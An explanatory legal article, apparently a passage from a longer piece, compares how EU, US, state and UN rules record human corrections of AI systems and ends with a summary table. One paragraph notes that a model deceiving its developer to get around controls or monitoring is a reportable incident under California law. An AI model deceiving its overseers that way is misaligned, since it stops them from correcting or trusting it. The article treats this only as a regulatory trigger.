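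Article 73(6) protects less evidence than it seems to. Once the provider has notified the authorities, the article no longer stops it from overwriting the faulty version, and it doesn't require the provider to keep a copy. It also doesn't bind a deployer that wipes its machines. Saving a snapshot before the patch would help a later investigation more than the notification would.

The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in 2025, and Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, an incident or malfunction under the draft may include system downtime as well as unexpected behaviour. If stopping the pumps' AI system had cut off a hospital's water and injured patients, the stop might therefore have been part of a reportable incident. The report would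 then have to distinguish harm caused by the system from harm caused by the correction.

### When do the EU rules apply?

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed most of the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

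The online text of Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act still shows its original start date of 2 August 2026. The article applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect until the rules for those systems start. The water company's provider could therefore install its patch today without worrying about Article 73(6), though other laws might still require it to report the flood.

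Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been working on ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for AI system logging, which was still a draft in 2025. The finished standard would be voluntary, and providers that followed it would be legally presumed to comply with the Act only if the EU also adopted it as a harmonised standard and cited it in its Official Journal.

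### Medical records that keep the old entry

Since 1997, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule 21 CFR 11.10(e) has required American drug and medical-device companies to keep a history of changes to their electronic records. Their systems must have secure, computer-generated audit trails that record the date and time whenever an operator creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not obscure what the record contained before, and the company has to keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record.

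If the invoice agent prepared records under this rule and the supervisor typed the right account number into its draft, the audit trail would have to show her change and keep the wrong number.

But suppose she only typed "check the account number" and the agent then changed the draft. The audit trail would preserve both versions, with times, but not her message, because the message is not a change to the record. Someone who read only the trail would think the agent had corrected its own mistake. The FDA wrote the rule for people who edit records directly, and it doesn't address a person who prompts a machine to make the edit.

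The rule also doesn't require a record of why someone made a change. The FDA's separate rule for laboratory safety studies, 21 CFR 58.130(e), requires any change to an automated data entry to show the reason, the date and the person responsible, and to leave the original entry readable.

### Reports from frontier developers

California and New York have laws for companies that develop the most advanced models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires them to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

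California requires an incident report to give only the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer could comply without mentioning that it had stopped the model or when it did so.

A successful correction can also remove the duty to report. Most of California's categories of reportable incident require actual harm, such as death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model. If an operator stops the model before anyone is hurt, the incident may not be reportable, even though the model behaved as it would have in a reportable case. The exception is deception. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, the incident can be reportable without any injury if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

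### Which rules require a record of the correction?

Regulation 157 comes closest to requiring the record that someone investigating a corrected agent would want. Most of the other rules require a log or a report but let the company decide whether to include the correction.

| Rule | Must the record identify a correction? | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Yes, including takeovers, how the driver made them, and suppressed input | In force |
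| UN Regulation 185 | Yes, at least when someone switches the system on or off | Expected to take effect around the end of January 2027 |
| US crash-reporting order | No, but a handover in the last 30 seconds doesn't remove the duty to report | Current version in force since June 2025 |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Not explicitly; only logs, plus the names of people who verify biometric matches | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
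| AI Act, Article 73(6) | No, but the provider must announce some alterations in advance | Little practical effect before December 2027 |
| 21 CFR 11.10(e) | Yes for a direct change to a record, no for an instruction to an agent | In force |
| California's frontier AI law | No, only a short incident report | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Mainly an incident report | From January 2027 |

The wholesaler can still use a contract to get what the law doesn't give it. It could require its agent's supplier to log every correction with its source, reason and time, keep those entries for as long as the payment records, and save a copy of the system before changing it after an incident. The clause would help only if the supplier's software can produce such entries, so the wholesaler should ask to see one before signing.
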